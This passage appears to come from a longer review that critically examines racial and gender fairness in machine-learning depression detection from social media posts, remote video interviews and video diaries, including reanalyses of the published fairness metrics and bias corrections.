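Aguirre and colleagues conclude that depression classifiers perform worse on people of colour. But the classifiers scored lowest on women of colour in one collection and highest on them in the other, and in CLPsych they did as well on men of colour as on White men. A consistent racial difference in how people write about depression should not change direction between collections. The published margins of error, at most 0.035, seem to describe only the average over the 100 retrainings. They don't reflect how few people of colour were in the test data.

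The share of depressed people in each group may also have affected the scores. Controls in the datasets were matched to depressed users by age and gender but not by race, so one racial group could have had a smaller share of depressed users, which lowers F1 even if the error rates are equal. This can't be the whole explanation, because the classifiers' error rates also differed between groups. The average difference on the team's equal opportunity measure was 25 percentage points in CLPsych and 18 in Multitask.

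### Larger and more balanced training sets

To test whether a shortage of data caused the gaps, Aguirre and colleagues trained classifiers on equal numbers of people from each group, then gradually added more. With equal numbers, the classifiers still made more errors for people of colour than for White users. Performance for the smaller groups kept improving after the researchers had no one left to add from those groups, so the classifiers were also learning from the other groups' data.

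They also rebalanced Multitask. With equal numbers in every group, F1 for men of colour rose only from 0.45 to 0.48, while F1 for White men fell from 0.83 to 0.68. The gap between them narrowed from 0.38 to 0.20, mainly because the classifier got worse for White men. Matching the groups to survey estimates of depression worked better for men of colour, raising their F1 to between 0.54 and 0.56. White users' F1 still fell by about 0.09.

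Aguirre and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to dataset size and balance and partly to differences in language. In CLPsych, the usual link between depression and first-person pronouns appeared among White users but not people of colour, and in Multitask it was missing only among men of colour. Words for anger and swearing distinguished depressed users only in the White groups of Multitask. These comparisons are weak evidence of a racial difference because a real effect is harder to detect in a small group. The researchers tested whether the effect was significant in each group, but they also needed to test whether it was significantly smaller among people of colour.

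Some of the errors had little to do with depression. In Multitask, tweets about the boy band One Direction were more common among depressed users. Aguirre and Dredze found that among men of colour, 95% of the writing on this topic came from misclassified users, compared with 2% to 16% in the other groups. The dataset had so few men of colour that one or two users who tweeted often about the band could account for the figure. The CLPsych classifier also performed poorly on African American English. Misclassified users accounted for 58% of its use among women of colour, the group with the lowest score, but only 25% among White women.

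### Gender on Reddit

Reddit users sometimes state their gender in a tag beside their name, so researchers don't have to infer it from their language. Sherman, Harrigian and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Gender in Deploying Social Media-Based Mental Health*, used these tags to train one depression model on men and another on women. They counted anyone who had posted in Reddit's depression forum as depressed, which would include someone asking for advice about a friend. They removed the forum posts before training.

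Both models did better on men. One scored 0.770 on men and 0.702 on women, and the other scored 0.758 and 0.707, so training on women alone did not remove the gap. Sherman and colleagues write that the models seemed to flag too many women. The test sets had only about 300 men and 265 women, so the gap could be due to chance. It also doesn't appear in all text data. *Cross-Demographic Portability of Deep NLP-Based Depression Models* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.827 for women and 0.825 for men on the larger of its two test sets.

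Sherman and colleagues also found that some phrases had opposite associations with depression in the men's and women's models. "My mum" was a sign of depression in the men's model and of its absence in the women's, while "my son" showed the reverse. A single model would have to give each phrase the same weight for men and women.

### Black and White users on Facebook

*Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) avoided several weaknesses of the Twitter research. Participants stated their own race, completed the PHQ-9 and agreed to share their Facebook posts. Rai and colleagues started with 2,121 people who had enough text, 438 of them Black, and selected 434 Black and 434 White Americans with similar ages and the same balance of women and men. The typical White participant had written about 14,300 words and the typical Black participant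 about 12,600.

In the combined sample, people with higher depression scores used "I", "me" and "my" more often, as earlier studies had found. But when the researchers tested for differences by race, they found this pattern only among White participants. Black participants used these words more than White participants overall, and at about the same rate whether or not they were depressed. Variation between people was similar in both groups, so a lack of it among Black participants doesn't explain the result.

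The results for negative emotion were more mixed. Rai and colleagues examined 23 topics (groups of words that tend to occur together) that expressed negative feelings and were related to depression in the whole sample. For five topics, the relationship differed significantly by race and appeared only among White participants. These topics were feeling like an outsider, anxiety about being an outsider, self-criticism, worthlessness and despair. The other 18 showed no significant racial difference, so the study does not show that negative words in general are unrelated to depression in Black people.

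Rai and colleagues then trained models to predict PHQ-9 scores from the posts. One set of models used word sequences, LIWC categories and topics, and another used BERT embeddings. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores for people left out of the training data, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Features and training group | White test group | Black test group |
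|---|---|---|
| Words and topics, trained on White users | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Words and topics, trained on Black users | 0.204 | 0.126 |
| BERT, trained on White users | 0.347 | 0.104 |
| BERT, trained on Black users | 0.161 | 0.058 |

The model trained and tested on White users explained about 15% of the variation in their depression scores, while the equivalent model for Black users explained less than 2%. Training on Black users instead of White ones did not improve predictions for Black users, with correlations of 0.126 and 0.132. In Science News' *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people’s Facebook posts*, Rai says the team repeated the experiment many times because they thought they had made a mistake.

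Under-representation does not seem to be the whole problem, because a model trained only on Black users worked less well for them than the other model did for White users. Each model learned from roughly 350 people at a time, which was enough to find a moderate relationship between White users' posts and depression. Data from thousands of Black participants might reveal rarer or weaker markers, but adding a few hundred to a mostly White dataset would probably not close the gap. Changing the threshold for one group would not help much either, because the model's scores barely distinguish more depressed Black users from less depressed ones.

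Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, questions the results because the models trained on Black users did better on White users than on Black users, when a model should normally do best on the group it was trained on. This difference may be due to chance. With 434 people in each group, correlations of 0.204 and 0.126 are not significantly different (p ≈ 0.24), nor are 0.161 and 0.058. The difference between 0.392 and 0.126 is far too large to attribute to chance.

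Wang's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Rai and colleagues used BERT's embeddings without fine-tuning the network for this task. Fine-tuning usually works better, and a weak method can miss information that is in the text. Wang therefore considers it premature to suggest, as they did, that depression may not show in Black people's language.

### Why the posts might reveal less

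People may hide their feelings in public. In *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, De Freitas (2024) argues that Black users have particular reason to do so, because their depression can be linked to experiences of racism. The paper argues that they would be more open in private messages or therapy. This fits the five topics, which include admissions of worthlessness and of not belonging. It fits the pronoun result less well, because Black participants used "I" more than White participants did, and the word reveals little by itself. Rai and colleagues suggest that the pronoun result has a cultural explanation, in that Black Americans may think of themselves both as individuals and as members of a group.

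The choice of platform could matter too. In *Predicting Depression From Language-Based Emotion Dynamics*, Facebook users who were more depressed posted more often, but depression was unrelated to posting frequency on Twitter. The links between depression and emotional language also differed between the two sites. The Facebook sample had only about 30 people. Rai and colleagues note that Black and White Americans are about equally likely to use Facebook, but the two groups may use it for different purposes.

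A third possibility is that the PHQ-9 measures depression less well in Black people. If all Black participants understated their symptoms by the same amount, the correlations would not change, because the order of their scores would stay the same. To weaken the correlations, the understatement would have to vary a great deal from person to person. Random error in the questionnaire could reduce a correlation of 0.392 to 0.126 only if the PHQ-9 were about a tenth as reliable for Black participants as for White ones. Rai and colleagues cite studies of measurement invariance that make such a large difference unlikely.

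Other differences between the groups could have contributed. Rai and colleagues matched participants only on age and gender, not on income or education, though they write that matching ruled out other variables. A narrower range of depression scores among Black participants would also weaken the correlation.

### Research on the markers since 2024

Newer studies have tested the markers themselves rather than repeating the comparison of Black and White Facebook users. In *A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression* (2025), adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety completed eight language tasks. No feature was consistently related to depression across the tasks, and machine learning predictions were only weakly related to actual scores. The markers may therefore be unreliable in general, so their failure in one group on one platform may reflect the setting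 as much as the group.

The topic of a post also matters. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms*, found that students with symptoms used more first-person singular pronouns when recalling a bad memory but not a good one. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive*, a 2026 study of young adults' stories about their own lives, likewise found linguistic markers of depressive symptoms only in negative stories. If Black and White users post about different things, pronoun use could be a better sign of depression in one group than in the other, even if depression affects both groups in the same way.

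A language's grammar can also make first-person pronouns a poor marker of depression. A 2026 study of Turkish adolescents, *Affective language and transdiagnostic symptom burden in clinically referred adolescents*, found no link between first-person singular words and depression. Turkish speakers can leave out "I" because the verb ending already identifies the speaker, so a program that counts pronouns misses much of what people say about themselves.

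Software can also misread emotion in a dialect. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested emotion models on 875 tweets from Los Angeles, some with many features of African American English and some with few. Among tweets that expressed no anger, SpanEmo, a widely used model, detected anger in 25% of those in General American English and 60% of those in African American English. Profanity was more closely related to the ratings of the models and of annotators from outside the community than to those of annotators from within it. One would expect this if the models had learned from biased labels to treat swearing as anger. Rai and colleagues counted words and topics instead of using such a model, but a depression detector that relied on one would receive a high anger score for many Black users who were neither angry nor depressed.

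*Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) excluded studies based only on social media from its meta-analysis. They argue that depressed people may change how much they post, and that in many datasets annotators decided who was depressed by reading the same posts the model later analysed. The second objection does not apply to Rai's study, which took its labels from a questionnaire. To separate the effect of race from that of the setting, researchers could ask Black and White participants with similar PHQ-9 scores to write privately about the same kind of bad experience. If the gap in prediction disappeared, public self-presentation or the choice of subject would be a more likely cause than a lasting difference in how depression affects language.

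## Race and gender in remote video interviews: face, voice, words and pulse compared

*Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments* (Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues, 2024) compared face, voice, words and pulse in the same 73 adults, whom researchers at Emory University in Atlanta interviewed over Zoom. Separate studies of voices, transcripts and posts can't show which modality works most equally across groups, because they used different people and labels. Cameron and colleagues compared face, voice and words by gender in American and Chinese data, but Jiang's team also compared racial groups and included the pulse, which software estimated from slight changes in the colour of the face.

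### The participants

Clinicians questioned each participant with the Mini-International Neuropsychiatric Interview (MINI), a structured diagnostic interview, and a psychiatrist confirmed the result. They found a current mental health condition, or one within the previous 12 months, in 51 people, and the other 22 were controls. The team meant to recruit people with depression, but anxiety disorders, post-traumatic stress, psychotic disorders and personality disorders also counted. The classifiers therefore learned to detect mental illness in general, and a racial gap could arise simply because the groups had different illnesses.

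The counts by group come from an early version of the team's first paper on these interviews, *Multimodal mental health assessment with remote interviews* (Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues).

| Group | With a condition | Controls | Share with a condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 38 | 13 | 75% |
| Men | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| White | 28 | 10 | 74% |
| Black | 10 | 7 | 59% |
| Asian | 9 | 2 | 82% |

For the racial comparison, Jiang and colleagues excluded the two Hispanic participants and four people of other or mixed race. They found no significant relationship between diagnosis and gender or race, but the sample was so small that even the 22-point difference between women and men could fail to reach significance. A learning algorithm could still use that difference. A classifier given only age, education, gender and race did better than chance, so features that act as proxies for gender could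 have helped here, as they could in DAIC-WOZ.

### From a Zoom call to a prediction

The team had described its system in *Multimodal Mental Health Digital Biomarker Analysis From Remote Interviews* (Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues, 2024). Once a second, one neural network estimates how likely the face is to show each of six emotions or a neutral expression, and another estimates 12 action units. For the voice, the software measures properties such as energy and the shape of the spectrum in windows of a tenth of a second. Language models estimate the emotion and the positive or negative tone of each utterance in the transcript. LLaMA-65B, a 2023 Meta model, also turns the whole transcript into an embedding of about 8,000 numbers.

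Each heartbeat pushes blood into the small vessels of the face, which slightly changes how much light the skin reflects. The software uses these changes to estimate the pulse. It finds the skin in each video frame, averages the red, green and blue values in 100 small regions, and converts them into a pulse wave for each region. Every second, it finds each region's strongest rhythm in a six-second window and takes the median across the regions as the heart rate.

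The system reduces most of these measurements to an average and a standard deviation for each person. It also uses a hidden Markov model, which treats a person as moving among unobserved states, each with its own typical measurements, and estimates the most likely state at each moment. The team used four states and recorded how long each person spent in each one and how often they entered it.

The classifiers may also have picked up the length of the interview from these records. The team added zeros to the end of shorter recordings to make them all equally long. One of the states came to represent this padding, and the features included the time spent in it. The team limited the audio to the open-ended part of the interview but describes no such limit for the video. If the video included the MINI, people with symptoms probably had longer recordings, because positive answers lead to follow-up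 questions. The accuracy of a face or pulse classifier could then come partly from the length of the interview, and we would learn less about faces or pulses by comparing that accuracy across racial groups.

Jiang and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each type of feature and combined the results by majority vote, which counts every classifier equally, and by weighted vote, which counts confident classifiers more. If three classifiers put the probability of illness at 52% and two put it at 5%, the majority vote flags the person but the weighted vote doesn't.

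### Two fairness ratios

The team measured fairness with two ratios, both of which equal 1 when the groups have the same rates. The demographic parity ratio is the lowest share flagged in any group divided by the highest, so it works like disparate impact with the smaller share always as the numerator. Because base rates differ between groups, even a perfect classifier would score only 0.71 for gender and 0.72 for race in this sample. For the equalised odds ratio, the team divided the lowest detection rate by the highest, did the same with the false alarm rates, and kept the smaller result. The team also calculated versions that compare each group only with the one it considered socially privileged, such as men or White participants.

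The equalised odds ratio for race depends heavily on the two Asian controls. Suppose a model flags three of the ten White controls, three of the seven Black controls and one of the two Asian controls. The false alarm rates are 30%, 43% and 50%, and the lowest divided by the highest is 0.60. If the model did not flag that one Asian control, the Asian rate would be zero and the equalised odds ratio would fall almost to zero.

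### Results by race, gender and modality

Across all the classifiers, F1 was higher for men than for women, and higher for White participants than for Black or Asian participants. F1 did not differ significantly between Black and Asian participants. Jiang and colleagues reported the F1 scores and fairness ratios for each modality in box plots, not a table, and their text gives the direction and p-value of most differences but not their size.

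The men's higher scores may not mean that the classifiers made fewer errors with men. The team describes its score as the average of the F1 for ill people and the F1 for healthy people, which depends on the proportion of people in the group who are ill. A classifier that correctly identified 70% of the ill people and 70% of the healthy people in every group would score about 0.70 for the men in this sample and 0.66 for the women. The team also calls the score "macro-weighted". If it weighted the two classes by size, the same classifier would score slightly higher for the women (0.72) than for the men, and the men's higher scores would need another explanation.

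Base rates explain the gap between White and Black participants less easily. With a plain average, the same classifier would score 0.70 for Black, 0.66 for White and 0.63 for Asian participants. Base rates could partly explain why scores were higher for White than for Asian participants, but on base rates alone, scores would be higher for Black than for White participants, the opposite of the actual result.

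No modality was the fairest for every characteristic, and the ranking changed sharply between race, gender, age and education. The pulse classifier and the majority vote were among the most accurate classifiers but were no fairer than less accurate ones. The weighted vote had better fairness ratios than the majority vote and only a slightly lower F1. In a sample this small, some ranks would change by chance even if all the modalities were equally fair.

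The clearest racial gap in a single modality was in the language results. With LLaMA-65B's embedding, F1 was lower for Black and Asian participants than for White ones, although the same classifier had reasonable ratios for gender, age and education. This agrees with the Facebook results of Rai and colleagues but not with those of GPT-4o-mini on DAIC-WOZ, where balanced accuracy was highest for African American participants. The racial gap could partly be a gap in education, since the team compared one characteristic at a time. Overall, F1 was higher for less educated participants than for more educated ones, but it was lower for them when the classifier used the emotional tone of their words.

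Both fairness ratios were lower for race than for any other characteristic. This is expected even without racial bias, because the racial comparison had three groups, one of them very small. The gap between the highest and lowest of three uncertain rates tends to be larger than the gap between two.

### Skin colour and the pulse signal

Measuring the pulse from video could be racially biased because melanin, the pigment that makes skin dark, absorbs light. The same heartbeat should therefore cause a smaller colour change in darker skin, and camera noise will hide more of it. The signal was already poor in these recordings. Jiang and colleagues report that the software discarded an average of 25.8% of it when calculating detailed measures of heart rhythm, even though they had set lenient quality limits.

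In the team's earlier analysis, people whose estimated heart rate moved between hidden states more often also reported more severe depression and anxiety. Random errors also make the estimate fluctuate, so a classifier that had learned this pattern might flag healthy people with dark skin more often if their estimates contain more errors.

Nobody has shown that this happened at Emory. Jiang and colleagues write that the effect of skin tone on the pulse estimate needs further investigation. Their software recognised emotions in 3,446 facial images with no significant difference in accuracy between skin tones, but a program can recognise a smile without measuring the faint colour changes used to estimate a pulse. They also found that video quality was unrelated to race and to the accuracy of the face and pulse classifiers. However, they defined low quality by resolution, camera angle, obstruction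 and lighting, so a sharp, well-lit video with a weak pulse signal would not have counted as low quality.

A direct test would record each person's pulse with a finger or chest sensor during the call and compare errors in the video-based pulse estimates across measured skin tones. Racial categories are a poor substitute for these measurements, since skin colour varies widely within them. Researchers would then have to show that false alarms or missed cases increase with those errors.

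### A hundred splits of the same people

Many of the p-values are below 0.001, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The team repeated five-fold cross-validation 100 times with different random splits, then compared the scores with rank tests, which assume independent observations. But the scores aren't independent, because every repetition used the same 17 Black and 11 Asian participants. The p-values from Junias and colleagues' repeated GPT-4o-mini runs have the same weakness.

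Suppose a classifier were right for 75% of the White participants and 65% of the Black participants. The 95% confidence interval for that 10-point gap, calculated from the number of people rather than the number of repetitions, would run from about 17 points in the Black participants' favour to 37 points in the White participants' favour.

### A separate threshold for each group

To reduce the gaps, Jiang and colleagues used a method from Hardt and colleagues that leaves the trained classifier unchanged and sets a separate threshold for each group. If a model gives ill Black patients systematically lower scores than ill White patients, a lower threshold for Black patients can raise their detection rate to match.

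This works well when the model ranks people equally well within each group. Suppose instead that, at a false alarm rate of 30%, it can detect 80% of ill White patients but only 65% of ill Black patients. No threshold can detect more ill Black patients without causing more false alarms. To equalise both rates while keeping false alarms at 30%, the method has to reduce White detection to 65% by choosing at random between a strict and a lenient threshold, so two White patients with the same score can get different results.

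The correction significantly improved the equalised odds ratios and lowered F1 by an average of 0.06. Classifiers that used LLaMA-65B or pulse dynamics were exceptions. In preliminary tests, building the fairness condition into training was less effective than changing the thresholds afterwards.

Correcting for one characteristic also improved the ratios for the others. That would happen if the classifiers had moved towards flagging everyone, as the fairness-regularised model of Junias and colleagues did. Flagging everyone in this sample would give an F1 of only 0.41, averaged over the ill and healthy classes. The corrections lowered F1 by 0.06 on average, so it is unlikely that all the classifiers went that far. Detection and false alarm rates for each group before and after the correction would show whether the classifiers moved in that direction.

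The threshold for Asian participants is especially doubtful, since the software had to learn it from at most two healthy people.

A later study, *Detecting cognitive impairment and psychological well-being among older adults* (Mu, Bibars and colleagues, 2026), applied similar features and the same kind of correction to video conversations with 39 people over 75, and performance fell much further. It did not compare racial groups because 34 of the 39 were White. For psychological well-being, split into high and low scores, the equalised odds ratio rose by between 0.41 and 0.65, but F1 fell by as much as 0.26 to 0.36. The best model had started at an F1 of 0.67, so losses of that size would leave it between 0.31 and 0.41. Giving everyone the same answer would score about 0.33. For several other outcomes, the equalised odds ratio stayed below 0.6 even after correction.

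### Using race to choose the threshold

A clinic that used separate thresholds would have to know each patient's race. Jiang's correction has no threshold for Hispanic patients, and the clinic would also need a policy for patients who are mixed race or decline to answer. A patient near a threshold could get a different result if a receptionist recorded a different race. The team corrected for race and gender separately, so a Black woman would have one threshold as a Black patient and another as a woman. Estimating a combined threshold would require data from enough ill and healthy Black women.

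American law complicates the choice further. A 2024 federal rule, which AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* reproduces, forbids healthcare providers to discriminate by race or sex through the tools they use to make decisions about patients. Providers must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race or sex as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A letter from HHS, the US health department, applies this duty to AI, and McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, a law firm's guide, notes that the rule covers tools that assess health status. A classifier with thresholds that differ by race would therefore need scrutiny even if its face and voice features did not include race.

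The rule does not ban race as an input, and a clinic could argue that it uses separate thresholds to reduce discrimination. But the National Law Review reports that the regulator had specifically criticised tools that adjust their output by race, because they may contribute to discrimination and poorer health.

In 2026 HHS stopped using disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). Patients may now find it harder to challenge a single threshold that misses more Black people, while a threshold that openly varies by race can still be challenged as unequal treatment. If a weak pulse signal turned out to cause the gap, a finger sensor would address it without anyone needing to record the patient's race.

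## Gender gaps in American and Chinese interviews when face, voice and words are combined

Combining voice and video could cancel some errors if a voice model tends to miss depressed men and a video model tends to miss depressed women, but it could widen the gender gap if both modalities favour the same gender. In 2024, Cameron and colleagues tested this on E-DAIC, the American set of 275 interviews, and the Chinese Multimodal Depression Corpus (CMDC), which has 78 participants.

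They trained seven common kinds of classifier, including logistic regression and a small neural network, on each of the seven combinations of face, voice and words in both datasets, which gave 98 sets of results. They used five-fold cross-validation and kept the proportions of depressed people and of women the same in every fold.

According to *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Multilingual Depression Detection and Severity Assessment* (2025), CMDC contains 26 patients with major depression (18 women and 8 men) and 52 healthy people (35 women and 17 men). Depression is about equally common in the women (34%) and the men (32%), so guessing a person's gender barely helps a model predict depression. Some participants lack video, and *Depression Diagnosis and Analysis via Multimodal Multi-order Factor Fusion* (2023) counts only 45 people with all three modalities, 19 of them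 depressed.

### Signs of depression in women and men

Before training any classifier, Cameron and colleagues tested whether depression changes women's and men's faces and voices in the same way. They used multivariate analysis of variance, which compares groups on several measurements at once. For CMDC, they ran the tests separately for each interview question.

Depressed and healthy people in CMDC differed in pitch, loudness and spectrum on all ten questions tested. On the seven questions with video, they differed in head position on six, in action units on three and in gaze on none. The effect of depression on the spectrum depended on gender for all ten questions, and the effect on loudness did for about six. None of the 21 facial tests showed an effect of depression that depended on gender, but they included 45 people, compared with 78 in the voice tests, and could have missed a modest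 difference in facial expression.

In E-DAIC, only gaze distinguished depressed from healthy people, and this result was weak (p = 0.04) and could easily be chance, given that it was one of six tests. No effect of depression depended on gender. These tests used summaries of whole interviews, which may have averaged away signs that appear only when a person talks about certain subjects.

### What the disparate impact figures mean

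Cameron and colleagues consider the neural network the best model for comparing the two datasets. Disparate impact is the rate of positive predictions for women divided by the rate for men.

| Modalities | CMDC accuracy | CMDC disparate impact | E-DAIC accuracy | E-DAIC disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 93% | 0.69 | 69% | 1.00 |
| Words | 79% | 1.10 | 70% | 1.08 |
| Face | 98% | 1.00 | 61% | 1.14 |
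| Voice and words | 93% | 0.66 | 68% | 0.99 |
| Voice and face | 98% | 1.00 | 62% | 1.02 |
| Words and face | 93% | 0.88 | 68% | 1.05 |
| All three | 96% | 0.92 | 68% | 1.03 |

In CMDC, a perfect detector would have a disparate impact of 1.06, so the voice model's 0.69 is well below the ideal. All seven kinds of classifier had a disparate impact below 1 when they used voice alone. This fits the finding that depression affects women's and men's voices differently, because a single rule for both may then work better for one gender.

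The gap still depends on very few people. If a model missed two of the 18 depressed women, falsely flagged three of the 17 healthy men and made no other mistakes, it would have a disparate impact of 0.69, an accuracy of 94% and an F1 of 0.91, almost exactly the published scores. The 95% confidence interval for the disparate impact would run from about 0.4 to 1.25.

In the E-DAIC figures, unlike the CMDC ones, "positive" seems to mean "not depressed". F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + errors), where TP is the share of people correctly labelled positive. The network with all three modalities was wrong for 32% of people and had an F1 of 0.80, so TP must be 64%. But Cheong, Kalkan and Gunes, in *FairReFuse* (2024), count only 24% of E-DAIC participants as depressed. The same calculation for the CMDC voice model gives a TP of about 32%, which is consistent with "positive" meaning "depressed", since a third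 of the participants were depressed.

The E-DAIC ratio therefore compares the shares of women and men whom the model cleared. If the model clears 80% of women and 70% of men, the ratio is 1.14, which looks close to equal, but the model flags 20% of women and 30% of men, a ratio of 0.67. The published scores imply roughly these figures for the face model. With all three modalities, the ratio of women flagged to men flagged is about 0.85. A perfect detector would have a ratio of 1.38, because 29% of the women in E-DAIC were depressed and 21% of the men. The E-DAIC ratios thus look fair even though the model flags women less often than men in a group where women are depressed more often.

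The E-DAIC network also found few depressed people of either gender. It classified 68% of participants correctly, but healthy people accounted for 64 of those 68 percentage points. The remaining 4 or so points represent roughly one in six of the depressed participants. Labelling everyone healthy would have given an accuracy of 76% and an F1 of 0.86, better than any of the classifiers. The network ranked people better than this suggests, with an AUC of 0.75, so a lower threshold would have found more of the depressed participants.

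### Culture or interview method

The models were far more accurate in CMDC than in E-DAIC. Cameron and colleagues suggest that depression may be easier to see in China or that the interviews may explain the gap, but they conclude that their data can't settle the question. The two datasets differ in both country and interview method. *MLlm-DR* (2025) explains that CMDC's 12 set questions correspond to the nine items of the PHQ-9, while the E-DAIC conversations were mostly open-ended. Chinese participants therefore had to talk about their symptoms, which Americans talking to Ellie could avoid doing.

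CMDC compares patients with healthy people, while E-DAIC divides its participants by questionnaire score and includes borderline cases. CMDC's depressed patients had an average age of 24, with nobody over 30, while its healthy group averaged 30 and included people up to 60. A model could have used signs of age in the face or voice to tell the groups apart. If questions about symptoms were the main reason for the high accuracy on CMDC, words would probably have been the most useful modality, but they were the least useful.

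To separate culture from method, researchers would have to use the same interview, recruitment and labels in both countries, as Cameron and colleagues recommend. If some people in each country answered the 12 questions and others spoke with a virtual interviewer, researchers could see how much each factor matters.

### Combining modalities helps only sometimes

Cameron and colleagues attribute the narrower range of disparate impact in CMDC to the extra information from combining modalities. The rise in the ratio from 0.69 with voice alone to 0.92 with face, voice and words seems to support this, but the models with video apparently used data from only 45 people. Comparisons within the same people support it less. Adding words to voice changed the ratio only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.66. Among the people with video, the ratio was 1.00 with the face alone and 0.92 with voice and words added.

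*FairReFuse* allows a similar comparison of face and voice in three datasets, including D-Vlog, a collection of 961 YouTube video diaries. The table gives the detection rate for one gender divided by the rate for the other, before any correction for bias. The researchers divided the smaller group's rate by the larger group's, so a ratio above 1 appears to favour men in D-Vlog and women in the other two datasets.

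| Dataset | Voice | Face | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-Vlog | 0.71 | 1.42 | 1.23 |
| DAIC-WOZ | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| E-DAIC | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

In D-Vlog, the voice model favoured women and the face model favoured men. Combining them partly cancelled the two biases, leaving a smaller gap than the face model alone. In E-DAIC, both modalities favoured men, but the combined model was closer to equality than either. In DAIC-WOZ, combining them made almost no difference compared with voice alone.

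Newer models have not made the effect more consistent. *FAIR_XAI* (Chiang, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) used two small vision-language models, Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-Vision, to turn the E-DAIC transcripts into features, and trained classifiers on these features together with measurements of the face and voice. With Qwen2-VL, the gender gap in detection rates rose from 15 percentage points with words alone to 31 with all three modalities. With Phi-3.5-Vision, it fell from 25 points to 11. The largest gap, 42 points, came from Qwen2-VL with words and face combined.

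Only 17 of the 56 people in this test set were depressed, so detecting one more person could change the gap by more than 10 points. Accuracy fell when the classifiers used all three modalities, from 68% to 61% with Qwen2-VL and from 71% to 63% with Phi-3.5-Vision. Labeling everyone as not depressed would have been 70% accurate. When Chiang and colleagues asked Phi-3.5-Vision for a diagnosis directly, adding descriptions of the face and voice to the transcript led to one more correct diagnosis and left the gender gap at 7 points.

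Knowing the speaker's gender may help a model interpret several modalities together. *Gender-aware Estimation of Depression Severity Level in a Multimodal Setting*, a 2021 study of DAIC-WOZ by Qureshi, Dias and colleagues, tested a combined model with and without each participant's gender. Adding gender lowered the mean squared error in predicting PHQ-8 scores from 24.12 to 20.06, which reduces a typical error from about 4.9 points to 4.5. It barely helped most single-modality models, and the researchers attribute the combined model's larger improvement to the small amount of data. They did not report errors separately for women and men, so the improvement does not show that the predictions became more equal.

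### Three standard corrections for video diaries

A research group centred on Cambridge has tried several ways to correct gender bias in models that combine modalities. In *Towards Gender Fairness for Mental Health Prediction* (2023), Cheong, Kuzucu and colleagues tested three established methods on D-Vlog. Women made 639 of the vlogs and men 322, but similar shares were labelled depressed (58% and 57%). Annotators assigned the labels by looking for statements about suicidal feelings or medication, rather than conducting diagnostic interviews.

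The uncorrected model used both face and voice and was 64% accurate. Its detection rate was 9% higher in relative terms for men than for women, and its equalised odds ratio was 1.84, where 1 means equality. The other scores suggest that the 1.84 reflects false alarms. If the test vlogs had the same make-up as the whole collection, the model wrongly flagged roughly 47% of healthy women's vlogs and 29% of healthy men's. It therefore made both kinds of mistake more often for women, even though it had twice as many vlogs from women as from men to learn from.

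Each correction changed a different stage of the process:

| Correction | How it works | Detection ratio, men to women | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.09 | 1.84 |
| Data augmentation | creates artificial men's examples by blending real ones | 1.25 | 2.13 |
| Loss reweighting | makes mistakes about men count more in training | 1.18 | 2.45 |
| Reject option | flags men whose predictions are close to the threshold | 1.38 | 1.42 |

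All three corrections increased the difference in detection rates. They treat the smaller group as the disadvantaged one, but in D-Vlog the smaller group was men, for whom the model already worked better. When Cheong and colleagues repeated the corrections in favour of women, the detection ratios still ranged from 1.16 to 1.24, and equalised odds from 1.87 to 2.27. Reweighting in favour of women produced a perfect 1.00 for the ratio of shares flagged, so a researcher who used only that measure would have missed the remaining bias.

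One cause may have been how the videos were prepared. The model needs inputs of equal length, so the software cut every vlog at 596 seconds, the average duration. This removed the end of 41% of women's vlogs and 30% of men's. Adding examples or changing their weights cannot restore the missing footage. Cheong and colleagues did not retrain the model on complete vlogs, which would have tested this explanation. They also suggest that depression may be harder to recognise in women.

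### A referee between face and voice

*FairReFuse*, from 2024, corrects each modality separately and then decides how to combine them for each person. Its causal graph treats gender as a confounder, something that influences both the recording and the features a network learns from it. The correction aims to calculate

P(depressed | do(recording)) = sum over genders s of P(depressed | recording, features typical of s) × P(s).

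Suppose the network estimates a 70% chance of depression when it pairs a voice with features typical of women, and 50% when it pairs the same voice with features typical of men. If the training data are half women and half men, the corrected estimate is 60%, whatever the speaker's gender. The network approximates this by storing an average set of features for each gender and mixing the two. The voice itself is still an input, so its pitch can reveal the speaker's gender.

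The system then compares each prediction with those for the five people whose features are most similar. If the voice model flags someone but none of the five people who sound most like them, its prediction is inconsistent. A small network takes the face and voice predictions and their consistency scores, and learns how much weight to give each prediction.

On D-Vlog, the referee brought the detection ratio from 1.23 with ordinary combination to 1.02, and equalised odds from 1.86 to 1.06. F1 rose from 0.59 to 0.70. But a much simpler method, which uses the prediction of the more confident of the two models, reached an F1 of 0.69 with ratios of 0.97 and 0.95. The referee therefore added little to group fairness on this dataset beyond the simpler method.

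The equal detection rates also came with many false positives. FairReFuse detected 82% of depressed vlogs, but only 61% of the vlogs it flagged were depressed, slightly more than the 58% in the whole collection. If the test set has the same mix, the system also flagged about 72% of the healthy vlogs. Flagging every vlog would then give a higher F1, 0.73, and equal detection rates.

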